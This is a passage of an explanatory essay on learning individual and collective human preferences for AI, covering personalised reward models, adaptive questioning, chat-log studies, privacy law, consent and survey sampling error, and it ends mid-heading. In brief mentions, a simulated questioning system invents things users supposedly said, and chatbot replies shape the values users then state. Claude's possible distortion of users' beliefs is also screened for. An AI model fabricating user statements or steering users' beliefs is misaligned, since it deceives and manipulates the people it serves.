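Suppose that earlier choices in Ana's village produced three features, and that the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Flood safety | Farmland kept | Cheap power |
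|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Embankment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Clara has not taken part before. She answers four questions about plans that are otherwise identical. If we ignore noise and set her weight on flood safety at 1, each answer narrows down the other two weights:

- She prefers one more point of farmland to one more point of flood safety, so her weight on farmland is above 1.
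- She prefers two more points of flood safety to one of farmland, so it is below 2.
- She prefers cheaper power to no change in the price, so her weight on power is above 0.
- She prefers one more point of flood safety to two of cheap power, so it is below 0.5.

The embankment's score for her is then between 4 and 6, and the dam's is between 3 and 4, so she will prefer the embankment, although nobody has asked her about either. Her answers don't show whether she would choose the dam over no change, which scores between 3 and 6. Finding that out would take a fifth question.

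Real answers are noisy. If Clara's weights are 1, 1.5 and 0.25, the embankment scores 5 and the dam 3.5, but under the Bradley-Terry formula she would still pick the dam 18% of the time. One such answer could put the estimate of her weights in the wrong range, so real systems ask more questions than there are weights.

### How many answers the experiments needed

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimated that 10 to 20 answers per person are enough. In tests on simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a single reward model for everyone. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. Using more than about six features brought little further improvement.

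They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned each person's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one reply was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was adapted to the volunteer. People chose the adapted reply 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This is encouraging, especially as the features came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers never saw a reply adapted to somebody else, so some of the 67% may come from changes that nearly everyone likes. In that case, it would overstate how much the system had learned about each person.

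*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive figure. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers learned features from 643 of these people, then fitted weights for another 643 using fewer than four examples from each. On new pairs of replies, their low-rank model predicted the second group's choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model trained on everybody.

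A later test did not reproduce this gain. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran LoRe and several other methods on almost the same group of PRISM participants, again averaging over 20 random splits.

| Accuracy for new PRISM users | Bose and colleagues, 2025 | Cai and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Cai's own method | | 65.2% |

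In Cai's test, LoRe did slightly worse than a shared model with no personalisation. Cai's own method, which starts each new person from weights chosen to be easy to adjust, beat the shared model by one point, but by only 0.7 when both started from the same pretrained model. Using more than two features hardly changed the result. On a second dataset, in which new users each gave 50 answers about summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe beat the shared model by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

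Because these gains are so small, it matters how predictable the choices were. In one simulated test of food preferences, noise in the users' choices limits accuracy to 66%, even for a method given their true tastes. If PRISM's participants are as inconsistent as those simulated users, 65% is close to the best possible accuracy. Repeating some of the questions would show how consistent they are, as it did for the interview-based twins.

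Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of users for whom each method did worst. Their own method was right about 38% of the time for this group, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck could produce almost the same figure, though they take it as a sign that some people's preferences are hard to learn. If a model had a 65% chance of being right on each of ten test pairs for every user, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. Most PRISM participants had only about six conversations, half of which were used for the test.

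Other results in this field are even weaker evidence about real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three datasets that it describes as widely used. Two of them construct their users' preferences from qualities of the replies, and the third builds its users by mixing existing reward models. A low-rank model should do well on users made by combining a few components. On the third dataset, LoRe reached 93% for new users with nine answers each, 22 points more than on PRISM.

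Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users partly because little suitable data exists. Their method needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies so that it can separate differences between people from differences between questions. PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add artificial judgements before they could use the data. Anyone planning to collect preferences from a large population could easily avoid this problem by asking everyone some of the same questions.

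### Choosing the next question

A system can learn more from each answer if it picks its questions well. Shenfeld and colleagues' method tracks all the weights consistent with a person's answers so far and looks for the pair of replies whose ranking varies most across those weights. It might ask Clara to compare the dam with no change, but it would not ask her to compare the dam with the embankment, because her answer would add little. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

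Language models also made it possible to ask people about their preferences in ordinary words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had a model write its own questions and follow-ups, and reported that this was sometimes more accurate than older methods and took people less effort. But *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to a reply that suited the user less than a generic one would have.

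Their own system, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who like detailed explanations often like worked examples too. CAPE then asks a new user whichever question should reveal the most about their whole profile, including preferences it will never ask about. After five questions, its replies matched 80.8% of users' stated preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. CAPE's model of preferences has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the language model has eight billion. This suggests that knowing how preferences go together matters more than having a powerful model ask the questions.

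The users were simulated, however. When they were more forthcoming, the rival system began inventing things they had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator accepted the inventions, whereas a real person might have objected.

The best evidence from real answers to questions about values comes from *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026). It used data from the 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, immigration, ethics and similar subjects. The system chose which of a person's recorded answers to look at next and stopped when no remaining answer was predicted to add much. On average it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire, or 8 to 14 questions depending on how the full set is counted. It kept 94% of the improvement it got from using all the answers, while a standard adaptive testing method kept at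 most 42%.

Xu and colleagues compared predictions made from a person's own answers with predictions made from a stranger's, a comparison missing from the study of 28 volunteers. Using the person's own answers improved accuracy moderately, by 8.7 percentage points when all the answers were available. Xu and colleagues had also reduced nearly every question to two possible answers, so their data don't distinguish someone who finds religion very important from someone who finds it rather important. CEV would need that distinction because it weighs the strength of people's wishes.

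Asking good questions and knowing when to stop are separate skills. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed details from requests and trained language models to recover them by asking simulated users. Training helped a great deal when the number of questions was fixed in advance. When the models could choose how many to ask, they stopped too early and missed details they could have recovered, so a fixed rule like Xu's is safer for now.

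### What a few answers leave out

Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different patterns, however cleverly a system chooses the questions. If eight billion people each gave ten answers, an average of nearly eight million people would share each pattern, and a model with no other information about them would have to treat them alike. A method that relies on ten answers therefore sorts people into types, and it works well only if those types capture the differences that matter for the decision.

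Suppose Clara's parents are buried in the valley and she would oppose any plan that floods their graves, but the village model has no feature for graves. The computer might fit her answers by giving farmland a large weight, and then wrongly predict that she would support moving the graveyard to make room for more fields. More answers would not fix this, because the computer adjusts only her weights, not the list of features. Someone would have to notice that the model fits her badly and go back to the expensive stage.

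Barreto and colleagues studied how that stage depends on who takes part. Their theoretical bound on the model's error shrinks towards zero as more people contribute, even if each gives a single answer. With a fixed number of people, it levels off above zero however many questions each answers. So for a given total number of answers, it is better to spread them across many people. The features also have to come from data that records who gave which answer. When they took features from an ordinary reward model, which ignores who answered, and fitted new weights for each user, the result did about as well as a model with no personalisation. Their own features gave about 70% accuracy after ten answers, though again the users were artificial, with arbitrary tastes such as liking or disliking adverbs.

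The bound assumes that contributors are a random draw from the population the model will serve. Features learned from Americans might not capture an obligation that is central to life somewhere else. Xu and colleagues tested a small step of this kind. They took the part of their system that turns answers into a profile, which they had trained on the World Values Survey, and applied it unchanged to a different questionnaire with 858 Americans. Personal information added little there with any method they tried. In a related test, 18 answers about whether the world is, broadly, a good or dangerous place improved predictions of people's opinions on medicine, science and risk by two percentage points. Both groups spoke English and lived in rich countries, so this was an easy case.

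Larger models aren't reliably better at judging individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested existing reward models on this task. In one model family, the 7-billion-parameter version got 75% right on questions about society and culture, while the 20-billion-parameter version got 67%.

### Surface preferences and the values behind them

Even when a model has the right features, a few choices may not show which of them a person cares about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, these doctors all practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants to understand her treatment or that she likes family doctors, and these conclusions would lead it to recommend different specialists.

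The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model sees a user make a series of choices between two AI tools. The user might always choose the tool that avoids harming people over the one that corrects past mistakes, and the harmless tool might always be the one that adapts to its user. The model then has to predict the user's choice when only the other tool adapts. It has generalised from the value if it predicts the harmless tool, and from the surface feature if it predicts the adaptable one.

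Across more than 100,000 predictions, nine models favoured the underlying value 30% of the time. Random guessing would favour it half of the time, and every model fell below that. Giving the models 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made no difference. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The newest of the nine came out in April 2025, so current models may behave differently.

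The 30% measures how often the models favour the value over the surface feature, not how accurate they are. In the first series of choices the two always go together, so the choices fit both explanations equally well. This is a small case of the identifiability problem, and it explains why 40 examples are no better than 5. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that they built a worst case, and that predicting from the value is not always the reasonable choice. In ordinary life the doctors would not all practise the same kind of medicine. Still, a model that favours surface features will need more varied evidence before it gets a person's values right, and ten answers leave little room for variety.

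One well-chosen question would resolve the ambiguity. A system could offer the patient a choice between a surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who explains nothing, or ask her directly. In a study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who were told which value a user held predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases. Language models were also highly accurate once they had this information, but they had difficulty inferring the value from choices. This is a good argument for the proposal to write down a theory of what someone wants and ask her to approve it.

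### Whether people endorse the result

People's approval of a statement means little if they read it differently. PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 answers. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people meant that the AI should cite sources, some that it should follow experts, and some that it should report unpopular views. They could all agree that "AI should tell the truth" but would disagree about what it should say on a disputed medical question. Many also attached conditions, such as what the AI should do by default and what it should do only on request, which a choice between two replies cannot express. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and may not show what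 people would say after more thought.

Two experiments from 2024 come closest to testing the approval step. In one, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a method they developed, moral graph elicitation, with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each person how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion, then drafted a short description of the value behind the answer, which the person could correct. Other participants judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and these judgements linked the values into a graph. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if it did not put their own value on top.

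The other experiment tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that looks for a position a small group can share. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the statement that wins this simulated vote, collects the members' criticisms, and revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased.

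Neither result shows that the statements are accurate. The Habermas Machine selects wording that it predicts people will approve, so their approval partly confirms that it predicts well. Clear writing would also win votes from people whose views it slightly misrepresents. An analysis of the texts provides some evidence about content, as it found that successful statements incorporated dissenters' objections as well as the majority's view. But members' opinions often converged during the process. The members who approve the final statement may have discovered that they already agreed, or the statement may have changed their minds. This distinction hardly matters for reaching a compromise, but it matters a great deal for measuring what people preferred before they were asked.

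People also tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves that would fit anybody. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then gave them all the same description, which they believed was their individual result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

The 89% who felt well represented are hard to interpret without knowing how many would also accept a description of someone else. Researchers could show each participant two descriptions, her own and one the chatbot wrote for another person, without telling her which is which. If 90% accept their own and 80% accept the other person's, the process has captured only a little about each participant. Researchers could also test whether the description a participant approved predicts her answers to questions that weren't used to write it. Better writing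 alone might raise the approval rate, but it wouldn't improve those predictions.

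## Records from deployed systems, and the permission needed to use them

The interview and questionnaire experiments all needed people to answer questions, but chatbot companies already hold a great deal of text that people typed for their own reasons. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If these records showed what people want, much of the data for a model of humanity's preferences would already exist.

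### What people write to chatbots

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and had a language model classify one message from each. About 49% of the messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code, and 11% expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything. Only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. At that average rate, someone who sent 26 messages a week would send about 25 such messages a year, though some people probably confide in a chatbot every night and others never do.

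OpenAI now publishes the study regularly under the name Signals. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The records are therefore getting longer and covering more of the world, but they are still mostly requests for help. They also show only part of each person's use, since *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out accounts that employers and schools manage.

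Requests for help contain some evidence about preferences. If Ana asks how to drain her lower field, she presumably cares about the field. But if she asks for a speech in favour of the dam, she may support it, or she may be helping her niece with homework.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, looked for values directly in conversations with Claude. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts. A language model then listed the values that Claude's replies showed and the values that users stated. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had it leave out values that users only implied. Suppose a user is choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, and writes that she wants to strengthen family bonds. The model would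 record "family bonds", but would not infer that she also cares about her poorer relatives.

Users stated no value in 54.9% of these conversations. If they stated none in the factual conversations either, only about one conversation in five overall included a stated value. A second classifier, used to label how Claude responded to users' values, found a value in 64.3% of the same conversations, so the count depends a good deal on how researchers define a value.

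Authenticity was the value users stated most often, in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency and clarity. It came up most in requests for marketing copy, fiction and help with careers, so many of these users were probably describing how they wanted a text to read. Wanting a cover letter to sound authentic doesn't show how someone would want a valley's water to be shared.

### How companies study conversations without reading them

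Nobody on Chatterji's team read the messages. Software removed names and other identifying details, then a language model assigned each message to a category from a fixed list, and the researchers saw only the categories. To compare messages with users' occupations, they worked through an outside partner that released no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would have been counted only as part of a broader group such as medical professionals.

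Huang and colleagues had a language model write short labels for each conversation rather than choose them from a fixed list. Software dropped any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations, and a clustering program grouped similar labels into families. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a long-term study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that cover more than 200 users.

These methods are designed to remove the link between a message and its sender, so they yield facts about populations. They could show that 300 people in Ana's region asked about flood insurance this month, but not that Ana was one of them, or what else she asked. They also hide rare preferences. If only 40 people worry about graves under a reservoir, as Clara does, a threshold of 100 removes them from the results. A version of Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition (CAV) that gave most weight to the worst-served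 person would need to find such people.

The companies still hold the original conversations and could use them to model individuals, but outsiders have to work through the companies. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, design their own analyses of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the designs before the analyses were run.

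Users seem to mind software reading their conversations less than they mind people reading them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, and when choosing between hypothetical services, they were willing to pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human readers out of their conversations. They might feel differently about software that built a model of them.

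### What a model can infer about one person

Researchers were inferring private traits from online records long before chatbots. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel did so using Facebook Likes, which mark approval of pages about music, brands and so on, from about 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It was much worse at predicting life satisfaction, with a correlation of only 0.17 between predicted and actual scores.

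Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar model with people's friends and relatives. Its judgements of personality correlated at 0.56 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with 0.49 for the friends and relatives. It needed about 10 Likes to judge more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend and 300 for a husband or wife. A correlation of 0.56 still accounts for less than a third of the variation in those descriptions, and personality is only loosely related to what someone wants from a particular project, such as a dam.

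Language models can make such inferences from ordinary text without special training. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They removed messages in which users described themselves outright, for example as a single mother. Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, then guessed three facts about each of 1,057 people from the remaining messages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model's answers are right with the share of each group's members it finds.

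| Fact about the user | Commonest answer for everybody | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of a person's history. Removing names and self-descriptions therefore does not make a history strongly anonymous. Some of these inferences were easy, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil.

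The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who discussed software as men, and fluent writers of English as Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. If a planner used it to fill in missing facts about the world's population, it might record a woman who programs in Lahore as an American man.

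Knowing someone's age, gender and country, even with certainty, would not reveal much about their preferences, since these facts hardly improved the accuracy of Park's twins. Political preferences are harder to infer than such facts. Zaman and Garimella had Google and YouTube records for 212 of the Indian users, and had asked which party they preferred in the 2024 election. The model scored 0.52 on this question from ChatGPT histories, 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from the videos people had watched. It predicted religion best from YouTube searches, at 0.83, and income best from Google searches, at 0.62. Since no single type of record was best for everything, anyone who wanted accurate models would have to combine them, which would make the collection more intrusive.

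### What the records leave out

Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million ChatGPT messages in Zaman and Garimella's full collection, and users disclosed it at a fairly steady rate throughout their histories. Most of it concerned jobs, studies, habits and moods. Political views made up 1.5% of these disclosures, or about one message in 200 overall.

Accounts don't always correspond to individual people. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of ChatGPT users to be somewhat too high, because one person may have two accounts, and someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in may look like a new user after clearing their browser's cookies. When a family shares a phone, one account may contain several people's conversations. Ana's history might include her brother's arguments for the dam, and a model would treat them as hers.

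Chatterji's sample excluded everyone who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages, as well as conversations that users had deleted. People who made these choices may well have unusual views about how much a powerful AI should know about them.

A chatbot's replies also influence what people write next. When Claude supported a value the user had expressed, the same value appeared on both sides of the conversation about 20% of the time, and Huang and colleagues could not tell which side had raised it first. Suppose Ana asks about the dam, the chatbot replies that resilience matters to a community, and Ana agrees that resilience is what she cares about. The log now contains a stated preference she may not have held before the conversation. If a company used its model of Ana to choose the chatbot's replies and then updated the model from her responses, it would partly be measuring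 its own influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a search for more serious effects of this kind. Automated classifiers examined about 1.5 million interactions with Claude from December 2025 for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A first screen passed 7.35% of them on for closer analysis, but the share with a real problem could be far smaller.

Anthropic learned much more from usage records about what people do with Claude than about how they feel about AI or what role they want it to have, so it began interviewing them.

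### A plan to record ten thousand lives

Chat logs cover many people but only a small part of each life. In the Kavli HUMAN Project's *Preliminary Study Design* (2015), researchers at New York University proposed collecting far more about each of 10,000 New Yorkers, in about 2,500 households, over 20 years. Roughly every three years, participants would spend half a day on a medical exam and give samples of blood, hair and stool. They would give the researchers access to their medical records and bank transactions. They would also answer a few questions on their phones each week, and the phones would record where they went and whom they contacted. The researchers expected this to cost about $10 million a year, or $1,000 per participant.

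Researchers could use a record like this to check one kind of evidence against another. If Ana called her lower field a burden in her weekly answers but spent her savings on draining it, they could see which better predicted her response to an offer to buy the field. They would still have to decide whether her response was a mistake.

Probably few people would agree to such a study. The designers hoped to recruit only 25% of those they approached, even with payments and repeated contacts. In 2017 the organisers told reporters that recruitment would start within months, but no results from the planned 10,000 people seem to have appeared. The project is therefore a precedent for designing such a record, but not for persuading people to be recorded for 20 years.

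### What the law requires

The company Measure Protocol already pays volunteers for their chatbot histories, and *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) relies on ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that these volunteers chose to contribute.

Collecting records from everybody lawfully would be much harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent. The organisation must state its purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Information that reveals someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation has extra protection. To use it, an organisation generally needs explicit consent or must qualify for a listed exception, such as one for scientific research with legal safeguards.

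The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The few weights that describe Ana in a low-rank preference model would probably be protected if they revealed her politics, even if she had only answered questions about drains.

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Deleting Ana's weights would be simple, but her answers would also have helped determine the features that the model uses for everyone else, and removing that influence might require retraining the model. Withdrawal also does not make earlier uses unlawful. If an AI had already acted on the preferences of humanity, withdrawing consent would not undo the effect of Ana's data on that decision.

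Consent also covers only the person who gives it, while most records concern other people too. Facebook estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Only about 300,000 people had installed the personality quiz that gathered the data, but it also collected their friends' information. A chat history can similarly reveal information about a user's family.

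Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, argue that consenting to the use of one's data is different from consenting to a model of one's mind. They imagine Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety, who lets his clinic use his records without understanding that it will test treatments on a simulation of him. A right to correct his data may not help him if the clinic's claim about him exists only in a model's internal numbers. Bonagiri and colleagues would require separate permissions for collecting data, modelling a person, running simulations and sharing the results. They also want safeguards that apply earlier than the GDPR's restrictions on some fully automated decisions, because a therapist who trusts the simulation may treat Diego differently before anyone makes a formal decision.

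In 2024, the US states of Colorado and California added neural data, meaning data from the nervous system, to the sensitive information their privacy laws protect. Montana and Connecticut passed laws covering it in 2025. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A recording of Ana's brain activity would count as neural data, but a profile of her beliefs based on her chats would not, though other parts of the same law may protect it. This distinction makes little sense if the aim is to protect her thoughts, because her chats probably reveal more of them than a brain scan currently would.

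UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and also covers some measurements from outside the brain, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states.

### People who cannot freely agree

Roughly 2.4 billion people are under 18. The GDPR requires online services that rely on consent to get a parent's permission for children under 16, though countries may lower the limit to 13. UNESCO recommends against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment. A parent's permission is a weak safeguard when the two disagree. For example, a fifteen-year-old who has stopped believing in her family's religion may not want her parents to authorise a model of her beliefs. Leaving children out, as Chatterji and colleagues did, protects them but omits the preferences of the people who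 would live longest with a powerful AI's decisions.

Consent means little where a government punishes refusal. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used an app that flagged people for things like using too much electricity or not socialising with their neighbours. People under that kind of surveillance have good reason to hide what they want, so a collection of their preferences would be unreliable. It would also be dangerous to anyone who had answered honestly.

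Researchers can protect such people if they need only the distribution of preferences. In a method called randomised response, each villager tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Let t be the true share who oppose the government's dam. The expected share of "yes" answers is then

0.5 + 0.5t

If 65% say "yes", about 30% oppose the dam. An official who sees Ana's "yes" cannot tell whether she opposes the dam or her coin landed heads. People have to trust the method, and it needs a larger sample because the coin adds noise. It also prevents anyone from building a reliable model of Ana, so a planner who wanted models of individuals would have to give up this protection.

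### Help and manipulation

Good models of individuals could be very useful to the people they describe. Before sending Diego a blunt message, his therapist might learn that it would shame him. Bonagiri and colleagues also mention aids for memory, communication and navigating a health system. An assistant that knew how much Ana's lower field meant to her could have shown her the map of the reservoir before she voted.

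The company that builds the dam could use the same model against Ana. If it showed that she usually follows her brother's advice, the company could try to persuade him first. It could also offer to buy her field just after a bad harvest. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent. They think greater accuracy could make such a model more dangerous, since it would show which fears and arguments work on that person.

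Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personal information adds to persuasion. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. GPT-4 had only basic facts about each person, so this result may not apply to a model built from years of conversations.

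A model can also do harm that nobody intends. In one of Bonagiri's examples, a system correctly predicts that a patient with unreliable transport will miss appointments, but labels the problem low motivation. In another, Diego's therapist becomes cautious with him because the model predicts he will drop out. This makes Diego trust the therapist less, and he drops out.

Bonagiri and colleagues also worry that institutions will consult simulated people because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to object. They want simulations to supplement participation but never replace it. This position is hard to reconcile with CEV, which could overrule what people say they want. If Ana says she supports the dam and her model predicts she would oppose it on reflection, somebody has to decide which to follow, and whoever controls the model may have a stake in that decision.

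## Surveys: who is missing, and whether a sample could replace a census

Surveys let people say for themselves what they want, which chat logs rarely do. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages. In one week of December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk with an AI interviewer. The largest earlier interview projects that Anthropic could find had about 60,000 participants each.

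The interviewer asked everybody the same main questions and made up its own follow-ups. When asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, about 19% mainly wanted to do better work, 14% to improve themselves or their wellbeing, and 11% to have more free time. Many people began by talking about productivity and changed direction when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia, for example, said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A log of requests for help with emails wouldn't show these reasons. But people asked for a deeper reason usually give one, and it may be the reason they would like to have rather than their actual one.

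All of these people had chosen to use Claude and then to be interviewed. About 23,000 lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. South Asia has about a quarter of the world's population but supplied only about 5,000 interviews. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees had already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before fears may have made their answers more positive. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study.

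### Users and non-users

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans, whether or not they used AI, in November and December 2025. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population aged 16 and over by state, age, gender, education and race. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points.

Comparing the two studies directly would be misleading because they asked different questions. In the survey, 48% of Americans chose curing diseases as one of their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. In the interviews, only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, including disease. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do for them personally, without showing them a list that included cures, so the lower figure doesn't show that Claude users care less about curing disease. Similarly, 22% of interviewees brought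 up jobs or the economy as a concern, while 64% of Americans said they were worried about job loss when the survey asked about it. That 64% includes everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so it is a poor measure of how strongly they felt.

A better comparison is between users and non-users who answered the same survey. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. There was also a 16-point gap in worry that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, from 46% of daily work users to 62% of people who never used AI at work. Heavy users differed little from Americans overall on whether the government should be involved in AI. Among the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted it involved, compared with 71% of all Americans. A survey of heavy users alone would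 therefore have been nearly right about support for government involvement but far too low on worry about jobs, and nobody could have told from those answers alone which estimate was wrong.

Extending a trend among users to non-users wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that interviewees whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs. Extending that trend would suggest that people who never use AI worry least, but in the American survey they worried more than daily users did.

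### How a billion answers can be worth less than a hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that three things determine how far a sample's average is from the average of the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion in question. If supporters of a plan are more likely than opponents to be in the sample, ρ is positive and the sample overstates support. The formula is exact for any sample, however it was collected, as long as people answer truthfully.

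Suppose a company asked 1.2 billion chatbot users a yes-or-no question and all of them answered. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the fraction who answered, f, is 0.146, and √((1 − f)/f) is about 2.4. If the data defect correlation were 0.05 and the world's population were evenly split on the question, the error would be 0.05 × 2.4 × 0.5, or about 6 percentage points.

Meng converts such errors into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. For large populations it is approximately

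f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.05, the 1.2 billion answers would give an estimate about as accurate as 69 random ones. The table shows the equivalent random sample size for different correlations, and the difference of opinion between chatbot users and everyone else that would produce each one.

| Data defect correlation | Difference between users and everyone else | Error | Effective sample size |
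|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 16 points | 13 points | 14 |
| 0.05 | 7 points | 6 points | 69 |
| 0.005 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 6,900 |

The first row uses the difference between daily users and non-users in the American survey on job loss. Nobody knows whether the difference is as large worldwide, but even an ordinary difference could make a billion answers nearly worthless.

Random selection works because it keeps ρ tiny. For a random sample from a population of 8.2 billion, ρ is typically about 0.00001, or one divided by the square root of the population. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, whatever its size. Chatbot users aren't randomly selected, so even a large group of them can be unrepresentative.

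Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.05, going from 600 million users to 1.2 billion would reduce the error from 9 points to 6. Halving the correlation at 1.2 billion users would reduce it from 6 to 3. The usual margin-of-error formula would give about 0.003 points for 1.2 billion answers, so the company would be almost certain of a wrong number.

The company could not calculate ρ from its own data either, because it has no data on the people who are missing. It would need the true figure for the whole population. Meng had that figure for the 2016 US presidential election and compared it with unweighted answers to a large YouGov study. The correlation for Trump's supporters was about −0.005, so they were slightly less likely than other people to be in the sample and state their preference. With that correlation, an estimate based on the answers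 of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one based on 400 randomly chosen voters.

### Surveys checked against vaccination records

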